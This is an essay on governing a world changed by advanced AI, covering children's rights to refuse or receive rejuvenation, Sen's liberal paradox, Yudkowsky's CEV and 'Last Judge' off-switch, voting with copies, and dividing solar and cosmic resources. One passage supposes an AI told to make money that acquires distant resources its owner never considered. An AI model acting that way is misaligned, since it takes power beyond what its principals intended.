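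If Lucy had leukaemia and a pill could cure it, her case would be like his, and a doctor should give her the pill. Her ageing is different because it won't kill her for about 70 years, and she can decide about it long before then. About one American child in a hundred dies before 18. If the village had 100 children and a similar death rate, this rule might save about one child in each generation, though doctors would treat more children than that.

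### A right to an open future

Joel Feinberg, whose standard for voluntary refusal would have protected Joan, argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future". She can't yet use some of her rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, so adults hold them in trust for her. A parent can violate these rights by closing off the options before she grows up. A father who gambles away his daughter's inheritance wrongs her in a similar way, even if she doesn't find out until she is 21.

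Feinberg wanted education to leave children with as many opportunities as possible, and he worried about schooling that prepares a child for only one way of life. On his view, Daniel must keep Lucy alive, teach her enough to live outside the village, and make sure she knows about the treatment.

The usual objection, which the philosopher Claudia Mills pressed in 2003, is that every upbringing closes some futures. A girl who practises the violin for five hours a day won't become an Olympic gymnast. Parents who expose their daughter to every religion, so that she can choose freely, stop her from growing up inside one. If Lucy got a cognitive implant at five, she could never have the childhood her grandmother had, and she might never feel at home in the village. Counting options doesn't help, because nobody can say whether six possible sports are worth more than one faith.

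This is a good objection to maximising options, but a more modest version of Feinberg's idea survives it. Lucy needs to be able to leave the village and live decently somewhere else, even if some other futures are closed to her. It also matters which losses she can reverse. At 18 she could still accept rejuvenation, but she couldn't undo an implant that had shaped her mind since she was five. The idea of an open future therefore often favours waiting, and it protects Daniel from enthusiasts who want to enhance his daughter early.

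It doesn't settle what to do about a treatment that works only in childhood, since either accepting or refusing it rules out some options for the child. Daniel should probably have the final say if Lucy's life would be good with or without the implant. But if people without it couldn't follow an ordinary conversation outside the village, withholding it would be more like never teaching Lucy to read.

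### Is the right to leave enough?

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, would ask much less of the village. He argued in a 1992 article and in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a liberal society should not interfere with communities as long as their members are free to leave. People disagree deeply about justice, and he didn't trust the state to settle these disagreements for everyone. A state with the power to correct every community's faults could also do far more harm than any one community. Kukathas accepted that some communities would leave their children uneducated or deny them ordinary medical care.

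That is a lot to accept, and children are the people least able to use the right to leave that he relied on. Lucy is eight, too young to leave, and if her parents refuse the leukaemia pill, she will die before she is old enough.

Susan Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. Girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early to obey. A woman with three children, no qualifications and no friends outside the community has a right of exit that she can hardly use. She may also lose everyone she loves if she leaves, and if she was raised to see leaving as unthinkable, she may never seriously consider it.

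Transformative AI would help with some of these problems. If everyone had an income, a woman who left the village could support herself without qualifications, and an AI tutor could teach her what she had missed. Kukathas thought people were really free to leave only if a wider society was open to them, and a rich society could easily afford to take them in. But AI would make Okin's last problem worse. A strict community could use it to read every message a girl receives and answer each of her doubts within seconds, which no community can do today. In Shlegeris's scenario, people could be free to leave for a thousand years without anyone thinking of doing so.

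A right of exit needs some support from outside the community. Every child should meet an adult who doesn't answer to her parents, and should know where she could go if she left and who would pay. This would also protect parents, because a child who stays after learning these things can't easily accuse them of trapping her.

### A newborn's preferences and an adult's

An AI might try to avoid the dispute between parents and state by asking what the child herself would want on reflection, her "extrapolated preference". One reader of the 2025 essay on a "Right to Normalcy" pointed out that the answer depends on how old she is when the AI asks, and guessed that a newborn's extrapolated preference would nearly always favour transformation, while an adult's rarely would. Adults' extrapolated preferences also wouldn't include strangers taking all their children away.

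The guess about newborns is plausible, since a baby has no parish or friends to lose. But for the same reason, she has very little to extrapolate, so the result would depend mostly on which upbringings someone chose for the AI to simulate. Suppose 98 per cent of the simulated Lucys who grow up in the transformed town want to be transformed, and 20 per cent of those who grow up in the village do. If the AI simulates 50 of each, 59 out of 100 want it. If it simulates 90 in the village and 10 in the town, about 28 do, even though Lucy is the same baby in both cases.

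Waiting until she is 18 doesn't solve the problem. By then she has real commitments, but Daniel may have spent 18 years making sure they matched his own. If an AI always deferred to adults' extrapolated preferences, it would reward the communities that shaped their children most thoroughly. Always deferring to the extrapolated preferences of newborns would probably empty every village within a generation.

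But on some questions the mixture hardly matters, since nearly every simulated Lucy would presumably be glad that a doctor had cured her at nine. Most would also want to have known what their options were, though some devout ones might not. Extrapolation gives fairly good grounds for overriding a parent when Lucys with different upbringings agree. They would disagree about an implant, and it is better to keep such questions open until Lucy can answer them.

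### Four settlements for Lucy

Under full parental control, Daniel decides everything until Lucy is 18. The village keeps its authority and its privacy, and doesn't have to let anyone in. Lucy might die of a disease that a pill would cure, or grow up without hearing that she had a choice. The arrangement would also harm the village, because its adults couldn't be sure that their children stayed because they believed in its way of life, and outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the village was mistreating them.

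A second settlement would guarantee Lucy a plain account of life elsewhere, suited to her age, and a choice at adulthood about whether to stay. At 18 she could live outside for a year with her costs paid. The Amish already leave baptism until late adolescence, which shows that a strict community can let its young people make the final commitment themselves. But the village would lose some of them, and it would shrink if its families were of ordinary size. If they were as large as Amish families, the village could probably maintain its population, unless the offer of a life lasting centuries drew far more young people away.

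Knowledge would also change childhood in the village. At ten, Lucy might ask why her grandmother is choosing to die. Agnes may have a good answer, but the question would be painful, and families in 2025 didn't have to face it.

The third settlement gives Lucy medical care whatever her parents believe. The village would lose a good deal of its self-government, since outside doctors could overrule parents at one of the worst moments of their lives. The rule should cover only conditions that would kill or seriously disable Lucy before she is old enough to decide. Otherwise, officials could count ageing as a childhood disease and use the rule to transform every child in the village.

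The fourth settlement allows no opt-out for minors, so every child is transformed and may return to an ordinary life at 18. The village could no longer bring up children in its own way and would depend on converts. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, relied on converts and adopted children, and they shrank from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful. If the treatment only stops ageing, this settlement would do almost nothing for Lucy that she couldn't do for herself at 18. It would make a real difference only for treatments that must start early, which are the hardest to undo if she later regrets them.

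The best arrangement for Lucy guarantees her both knowledge and medical care, and otherwise leaves her upbringing to her parents. The village would risk losing her but would not have to give her up. Daniel may still believe that telling her about the treatment endangers her soul, in which case only full parental control would satisfy him.

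## Who settles the changes that no one can escape, and who gets which resources?

Lucy can decline rejuvenation at 18, and Joan can keep declining it at 80, but neither can decline a change to the whole planet. If governments cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles through the upper atmosphere, the sky changes over Daniel's village too. If a company surrounds the Sun with machines that collect its light, the Sun changes for everyone on Earth. One person could opt out of such a change only by stopping it for everyone.

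Keeping things as they are also favors some people over others. Suppose the world votes on a plan to cool the climate by one degree. If the plan passes, some northern farmers lose a few weeks of their growing season, and if it fails, some coastal towns flood. Either way, some people have to live in a climate they voted against. So the choice of voting rule matters, and each rule tends to lead to a different kind of mistake.

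Majority rule gives every vote the same weight, however much each voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose that out of 100 people, 55 would each gain 1 unit from a change and 45 would each lose 3. A majority would pass it, although the losses come to 135 and the gains to 55. Requiring a two-thirds majority would block this change, but it would also block one that gave 60 people 3 units each and took 1 from each of the other 40. A supermajority rule favours whatever happens when nobody acts. That is useful when a proposed change is dangerous and permanent, but much less so when doing nothing causes harm, as it does when the sea is rising.

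An individual veto would give each person the same control over the climate that Joan has over her body. If only one person in a million objected to the cooling plan, 8,000 people in a world of eight billion could each stop it. Some people who didn't mind the plan would also object, hoping to be paid to withdraw their objections.

Entrenched rights, which no ordinary vote can remove, protect unpopular people without letting each of them block everything. They work best for things a person can have without controlling anyone else, such as freedom from forced injections. They work badly for the climate, because a farmer's right to stable seasons and a family's right not to be flooded can't both be absolute. Entrenchment also makes a mistaken right very hard to remove.

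Yudkowsky's CEV would correct the error in the first example, because a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one of 60 per cent. But his AI would model people's minds, while voters in an ordinary election would have to report how strongly they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. It would be easier for an election to require a larger majority for changes that are harder to reverse. A simple majority might be enough for a five-year trial of the particles, which fall out of the air within a few years. Taking the planet Mercury apart to build solar collectors should need much wider agreement.

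### Sen's liberal paradox

These problems can arise even when people decide only about their own bodies. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1970) began from the common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly, for instance, is your own business even if most of your neighbours have a view. Sen found that even this modest freedom can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which hardly anyone questions: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

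Suppose the town's clinic has one cognitive implant left, and the only candidates are Agnes and Joan's nephew, Tom. There are three options:

- a: only Agnes has the implant
- b: only Tom has it
- c: neither has it

Agnes would like nobody to have it. If somebody must, she would rather it were her, because she trusts her own faith to survive the implant and thinks Tom would become unbearable. So she ranks the options c, a, b. Tom is so keen to see Agnes enlightened that he would give up the implant for her sake, but he would rather have it himself than see it wasted. He ranks them a, b, c. The paradox then takes three steps:

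1. Options a and c differ only in whether Agnes has the implant, so she decides between them. She prefers c, so c beats a.
2. Options b and c differ only in whether Tom has it, so he decides between them. He prefers b, so b beats c.
3. Agnes and Tom both prefer a to b, so a beats b.

Whichever option the town picks, another one beats it.

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes G. A. Cohen's summary of Sen's own example, which involves a pornographic book. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to read the book himself, and Prude would rather read it than let Lewd read it. So they agree that Prude alone should read it, although Prude would prefer that nobody did.

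The paradox arises even when the two decisions have no option in common. Suppose Agnes decides between p and q and prefers p, while Tom decides between r and s and prefers r. If Agnes ranks the four options s, p, q, r and Tom ranks them q, r, s, p, then p beats q by Agnes's decision, r beats s by Tom's, and q beats r and s beats p because both people prefer them. Every option therefore loses to another, so no rule can give even two people one decision each, follow every unanimous preference, and always find an option that nothing beats. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) reviews economists' debates about the paradox from the 1970s to the 1990s.

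The trouble comes from preferences about other people's lives, but a rule that ignored all of them would discard most of what the parish wants. Ignoring Tom's wish to improve Agnes would be no loss. But Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* points out that such nosiness is common in a free society. In Joan's town it is also often reasonable. Joan, for example, has good reason to care whether the choir stops ageing.

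### Two ways out

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that a person's right should lapse when using it would backfire on her. As Karni (1976) defines it in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, roughly, Agnes waives her right to have c instead of a if there is a third option that she likes no better than a, and that other people could bring about in place of c through their own rights or a unanimous preference. Option b meets this condition because Agnes likes it less than a, and if she insisted on c, Tom could use his own right to replace c with b. Her right therefore lapses. Since a beats b and b beats c, nothing now beats a, so Agnes gets the only implant even though she wanted nobody to have one.

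She and Tom might have agreed on this anyway, since they both prefer it to b. But Gibbard's rule infers the waiver from her ranking, so people can gain by lying about what they want. In his example, Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. In Karni's version, Angelina wants to marry Edwin, but would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, they stay single. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin loses his right to stay single and she marries him.

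Tom could trick Agnes in the same way. Suppose he really ranks the options a, c, b, because he wants Agnes to have the implant but doesn't want it himself. If he says so, neither of them gets it. If he threatens to take it, Agnes has to have it. She could bluff too, by claiming that she would rather Tom had the implant than have it herself. If both keep bluffing, Tom gets it, which is the result they both like least.

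The rule is also odd because whether Agnes gets the implant depends on whether an option that nobody ends up with was available. If Tom's doctor discovered that his body would reject the implant, option b would disappear, Agnes would keep her right, and the result would be c. As Karni puts it, justice becomes relative to the options people have. That seems especially awkward when technology keeps adding options, because any new treatment might cancel somebody's existing right.

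Nozick rejected the idea that rights should help to rank the options. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains that he saw rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals. In his response to the paradox, quoted by Mezzetti, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among whatever remains, "if there are any choices left to make!" So Agnes declines the implant, Tom takes it, and the result is b.

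They would both have preferred a, and Nozick's view lets them agree to it. Agnes could promise to take the implant if Tom gave it up. But neither has to make such an offer, so people will sometimes end up with a result they all like less than another. For decisions about bodies, this drawback seems worth accepting. Tom can still bluff, but Agnes keeps her right unless she chooses to give in.

Nozick's answer is less helpful for decisions about the Sun. If everyone had a right to unaltered sunlight, no choices would be left, and if nobody did, the first company to build collectors would decide for everyone else. Somebody has to settle what rights people have before they can exercise them. Suzumura studies a society that collectively chooses which rights to give individuals, and identifies when it can do so consistently. Even people who want individuals to decide as much as possible may have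 to start with a collective decision.

### Why CEV begins collectively

Yudkowsky came to the same view about designing an AI. He considered building one that would give each person her own extrapolated wish instead of looking for agreement across humanity. Joan would probably find that reassuring. He thought it might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start, because the choice was "a one-way hatch". A collective procedure can decide to let individuals rule themselves, but an individual procedure can't become collective, because nobody within it has the authority to change how different people's wishes interact. Any mistake the programmers made in the rules for that interaction would be permanent. For example, they would have to define an individual correctly on the first attempt, including whether chimpanzees count.

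Yudkowsky's hardest case is babies. The expectation that a baby will become an ordinary adult comes mostly from its parents and genes, and he doubted that a six-month-old has this aim. An AI that served only the baby's extrapolated wishes might turn it into something extremely intelligent that never became recognisably human, and the parents would have no say. He thought most people would want to prevent this, though he allowed that a later civilisation might think him wrong.

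Christian Rovner, the questioner who objected that CEV could coerce people, wanted a protected right to control himself, but not other people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI built on libertarian rules would still impose libertarianism on humanity. He conceded that if libertarianism was correct, his own design was wrong. He said he had once opposed even the slightest touch without consent but was no longer sure. Rovner thought he understood the argument but was still uncomfortable with it.

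His discomfort seems justified, because the argument assumes that a collective procedure leaves people able to change course later, and Yudkowsky admits that it might not. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity voted to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, those people couldn't vote themselves back in. And if a majority had Joan transformed, a later decision in favour of individual rule would come too late for her.

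A compromise would start with collective decisions but forbid the AI to alter the body or mind of any adult who refuses. Yudkowsky would object that this builds in a right that might turn out to be a mistake. If it did, humanity could still transform the refusers later, but it might never be able to restore people it had transformed too soon. Some refusers would die in the meantime, a risk they had chosen to take.

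### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main protection against a terrible result was a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would check the outcome before the AI acted. The Judge could answer only yes or no, because a person who could keep adjusting the outcome until she liked it would in effect rule the world. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would let the programmers try perhaps three different procedures before they gave up, since rejecting one outcome after another is also a way of steering.

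He tested his rules by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the AI and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them not to check whether everyone ended up sharing their religion, so he thought he had to follow the same advice. If Joan wants the Judge to reject any world without parishes, she should apply the same test and ask whether she would let Tom reject any world without implants.

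One judge could easily make a mistake. Suppose a judge has a 20 per cent chance of approving a terrible outcome and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a good one. If five such judges must all say yes, and their errors are independent, the chance of approving a terrible outcome falls to about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵), but the chance of rejecting a good one rises to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). That may be sensible if a rejection only means trying again, but not if people are dying while they wait. Real judges' errors would be less independent, because people of the same period tend to share its prejudices. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a Last Judge was necessary, and he thought it would be difficult to set one up safely.

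### Who will have the vote?

A Last Judge decides only once, but if people keep holding elections after the transition, a lot depends on who may vote. Buck Shlegeris thinks it plausible that only people who were alive at the transition will be able to vote, because otherwise all power would go to whoever made the most descendants. If an upload and all her copies each made another copy every day, they would outnumber eight billion people in 33 days. But Shlegeris worries that a fixed electorate could make members of sealed religious communities an important group of voters forever.

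That could happen only if they accepted treatment for ageing. People who refuse it lose their votes when they die, while transformed people keep theirs. The 200 refusers in Joan's town would begin with 2 per cent of its votes and have none a century later. Lucy's children couldn't vote either, because they were born too late. An electorate limited to people alive in 2025 would gradually lose those who most wanted to keep life as it was then.

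Voters could instead leave their votes to their heirs, and copies could share one vote with the original person. The refusers' descendants would then keep their 2 per cent, and nobody could gain power by making copies. But if the 200 became 4,000, each would have a twentieth of a vote, and Lucy's granddaughter might fairly ask why a man born in 1990 should have twenty times her say over what happens to the Sun. But counting every person equally favours whoever multiplies fastest, so a system that does so would probably also need some limit on copying.

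### How much sunlight does Earth use?

The voters might find a compromise over the Sun itself, because Earth uses very little of it. Sunlight spreads out in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth's distance, d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, whose radius is R, intercepts a disc of that light with an area of πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, given Earth's radius (R) of 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun (d) of 149.6 million kilometres. People could therefore collect nearly all of the Sun's energy and leave Earth as much sunlight as it has now. Even a gap in the collectors wide enough to light the Moon throughout its orbit would let through only about one part in 600,000 of the Sun's output.

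The rest of the arrangement would be harder. The gap would have to follow Earth round the Sun. The collectors would also give off heat. If they surrounded the Sun inside Earth's orbit and radiated that heat evenly, Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now, so they would have to direct most of the heat away from Earth. Venus would fade from the evening sky unless the collectors left a gap for it too. Joan wanted a night sky with no industry in it, so she still wouldn't get everything she wanted. She would also depend on the owners never closing the gap.

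### Near resources and distant ones

*Stratified Utopia* applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. It contrasts mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying a weekend, with exotic ones, such as creating as much happiness as possible. Human-scale resources are enough to satisfy mundane values, which are attached to particular places. For exotic values, twice as many galaxies may be twice as good, and it hardly matters where they are. The essay therefore argues that the two kinds of values can be satisfied in different regions of space.

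The essay also considers dividing up time, with ordinary life everywhere for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. It argues for dividing space instead, because dividing time would mean that someone eventually evicts people's descendants and takes over their sacred places.

It uses a small model to explain why both sides might accept a division by location. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y their share of distant ones. The two sides' utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for each, are

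mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic: x + 100y.

Suppose the side with mundane values cares 100 times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, and the side with exotic values has the reverse preference. If they split both kinds equally, each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, each gets 100, which is 49.5 more than under the equal split. The opposite division would leave each with 1. Under Nash bargaining, a standard theory of fair agreements, the best deal is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Starting from the equal split, that deal gives the mundane side everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant.

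Joan's side could get this deal with far less power than the exotic side, but it would need some. If the exotic side began with 90 per cent of both kinds of resources, it would still do best under Nash's rule by giving up its nearby share to get the remaining distant resources. This changes once one side starts with more than about 98 per cent. If the exotic side began with 99 per cent of everything, it would have so little left to gain that it would also keep about half of the nearby resources.

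The model also leaves out people who want a strange life near home. A reader asked whether somebody who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, and the author thought this plausible. The author also imagined that everyone could stay on Earth while having millions of copies in space, and could agree that only the copies on Earth had to remain traditionally human. This would satisfy people who think of their copies as themselves, but it wouldn't help Tom much if he thinks of his copies as other people, because he would still grow old.

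### How likely is such a division?

The essay's author gives it a likelihood of about 5 per cent. This comes from multiplying four rough estimates. There is a 75 per cent chance that resources go to those who value them most, a 50 per cent chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, a 45 per cent chance that they still want different things when the division takes place, and a 30 per cent chance that it lasts:

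0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05.

The author says these numbers could easily change with more thought. A critical reader thought the essay had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it, and the author accepted this as fair. The 5 per cent is therefore one person's guess about an idea they find appealing.

The overall estimate may still be too pessimistic for Joan's purposes. The author wanted the division to last over cosmic timescales, but Joan and her great-grandchildren would benefit from one that lasted 300 years. The product of the other estimates, leaving out the last, is about 17 per cent, which is the chance that the division happens at all.

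The third estimate seems the most doubtful for ordinary life. Some ordinary people want status, and a person who wants to be richer than his neighbour may want more galaxies if his neighbour has some. Someone might also tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI could acquire distant resources its owner had never thought about. Reflection could also change what ordinary people want, though the author suggests that people attached to ordinary life may refuse the kinds of reflection that would make them want the stars. This is plausible and fits Joan's wish not to have her preferences extrapolated too far.

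### When distance doesn't help

Some people object to what others do, no matter where they do it. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* described a person who sees nature as a hell of suffering and another who would find it torture to live in an environment managed entirely by AI. The first wants somebody to intervene in every forest, while the second wants the forests left alone. The author replied that people who worry most about wild animals tend to care about the total amount of suffering, so they should care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth.

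That is a good reply to someone who only weighs total happiness against total suffering, since a galaxy of happy creatures could outweigh every hungry fawn on Earth. But it doesn't answer someone who thinks it's wrong to let a fawn starve when she could feed it, because happy creatures elsewhere don't feed the fawn. The author admitted having no good answer for people who simply want Earth free of suffering, but thought such people were rare.

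Suppose instead that the exotic side loses up to 60 points when all the land near Earth stays wild, and that this loss shrinks in proportion as it takes over more of the land. Dividing by location would then give it only 40 points. Nash's rule would let it manage about 9 per cent of the nearby resources, leaving the mundane side with 91 points and the exotic side with 45. Both would still do better than under an equal split, but the exotic side would be far from satisfied, and some of the wilderness would be gone.

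Preferences of the kind that produced Sen's paradox cause the same difficulty on a much larger scale when defenders of ordinary life care about distant places. Agnes might believe that a being without a natural death is an offence to God in any galaxy. Many of the French respondents wanted to ban life extension outright, and moving it a billion light years away might not satisfy them. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future controlled by AI successors might seem to lack what people now care about, even if the successors did nothing cruel. Someone with this view could want the whole universe to stay human.

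People can also want the same small piece of land, such as a holy site. *Stratified Utopia* acknowledges the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some Jews would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt, and many Muslims would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. More resources don't help because neither group wants a different site. They could share the site or agree to leave it as it is, but at least one group would still have something to mourn.

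### Trade between moral views

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse study such agreements in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay. In what they call moral trade, people exchange things because of their moral views. In their simplest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

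On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could keep the Milky Way while a small group of utilitarians used all the other galaxies we can reach. Trade could also help people who have little power. If most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could offer them something in return for doing so. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. If one values bliss and the other values wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

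This is encouraging for Joan because what she wants would take only a small share of all resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small share could nearly satisfy many views that don't demand more and more, and that we should try to provide it. Advanced AI might also make agreements easier to find and enforce, so that the owners of the solar collectors couldn't simply break their promise to keep the gap open.

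Trade works much less well when both groups want as much as possible. If one wants to fill every galaxy with bliss and the other wants to fill every galaxy with knowledge, neither can give up a galaxy without losing much of what it wants, unless one use serves both aims. Groups can also be too alike to trade. If Annie and Bob worship different gods and can't worship both at once, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The two groups in Jerusalem have a similar problem, since both highly value the same place.

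The timing of agreements also matters. Someone who isn't yet rich might give up her claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a secure home and good health. Once she has these and much more, her only remaining wishes may be ones that always call for more, which would make her harder to satisfy. That is a reason to make agreements early. But an early agreement would also bind people before they had much chance to think, and they might give away something their grandchildren would badly want.

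The outcome also depends on who holds power and what happens if the talks fail. If a few people control nearly everything, some views may have nobody to represent them, and, as in the 99 per cent example, the powerful may gain too little from a deal to offer the others much. A majority could also ban something that matters little to it but greatly to a minority. For example, a world vote might ban funeral teas as a health risk even though most voters had never attended one.

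MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob does badly whether or not he gives in, and would be better off if Alice had never existed. Even if nobody carried out such a threat, people with strong moral concerns could lose most of what they had.

Joan would be easy to threaten because she wants few things and can't replace them. A company that threatened to build on the churchyard could get almost anything from her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, though they aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that did so. The system would also need a way to distinguish threats from honest statements of intent. When Tom says he will take the last implant unless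 Agnes does, that is a threat if he doesn't want it and an honest statement of his plans if he does.
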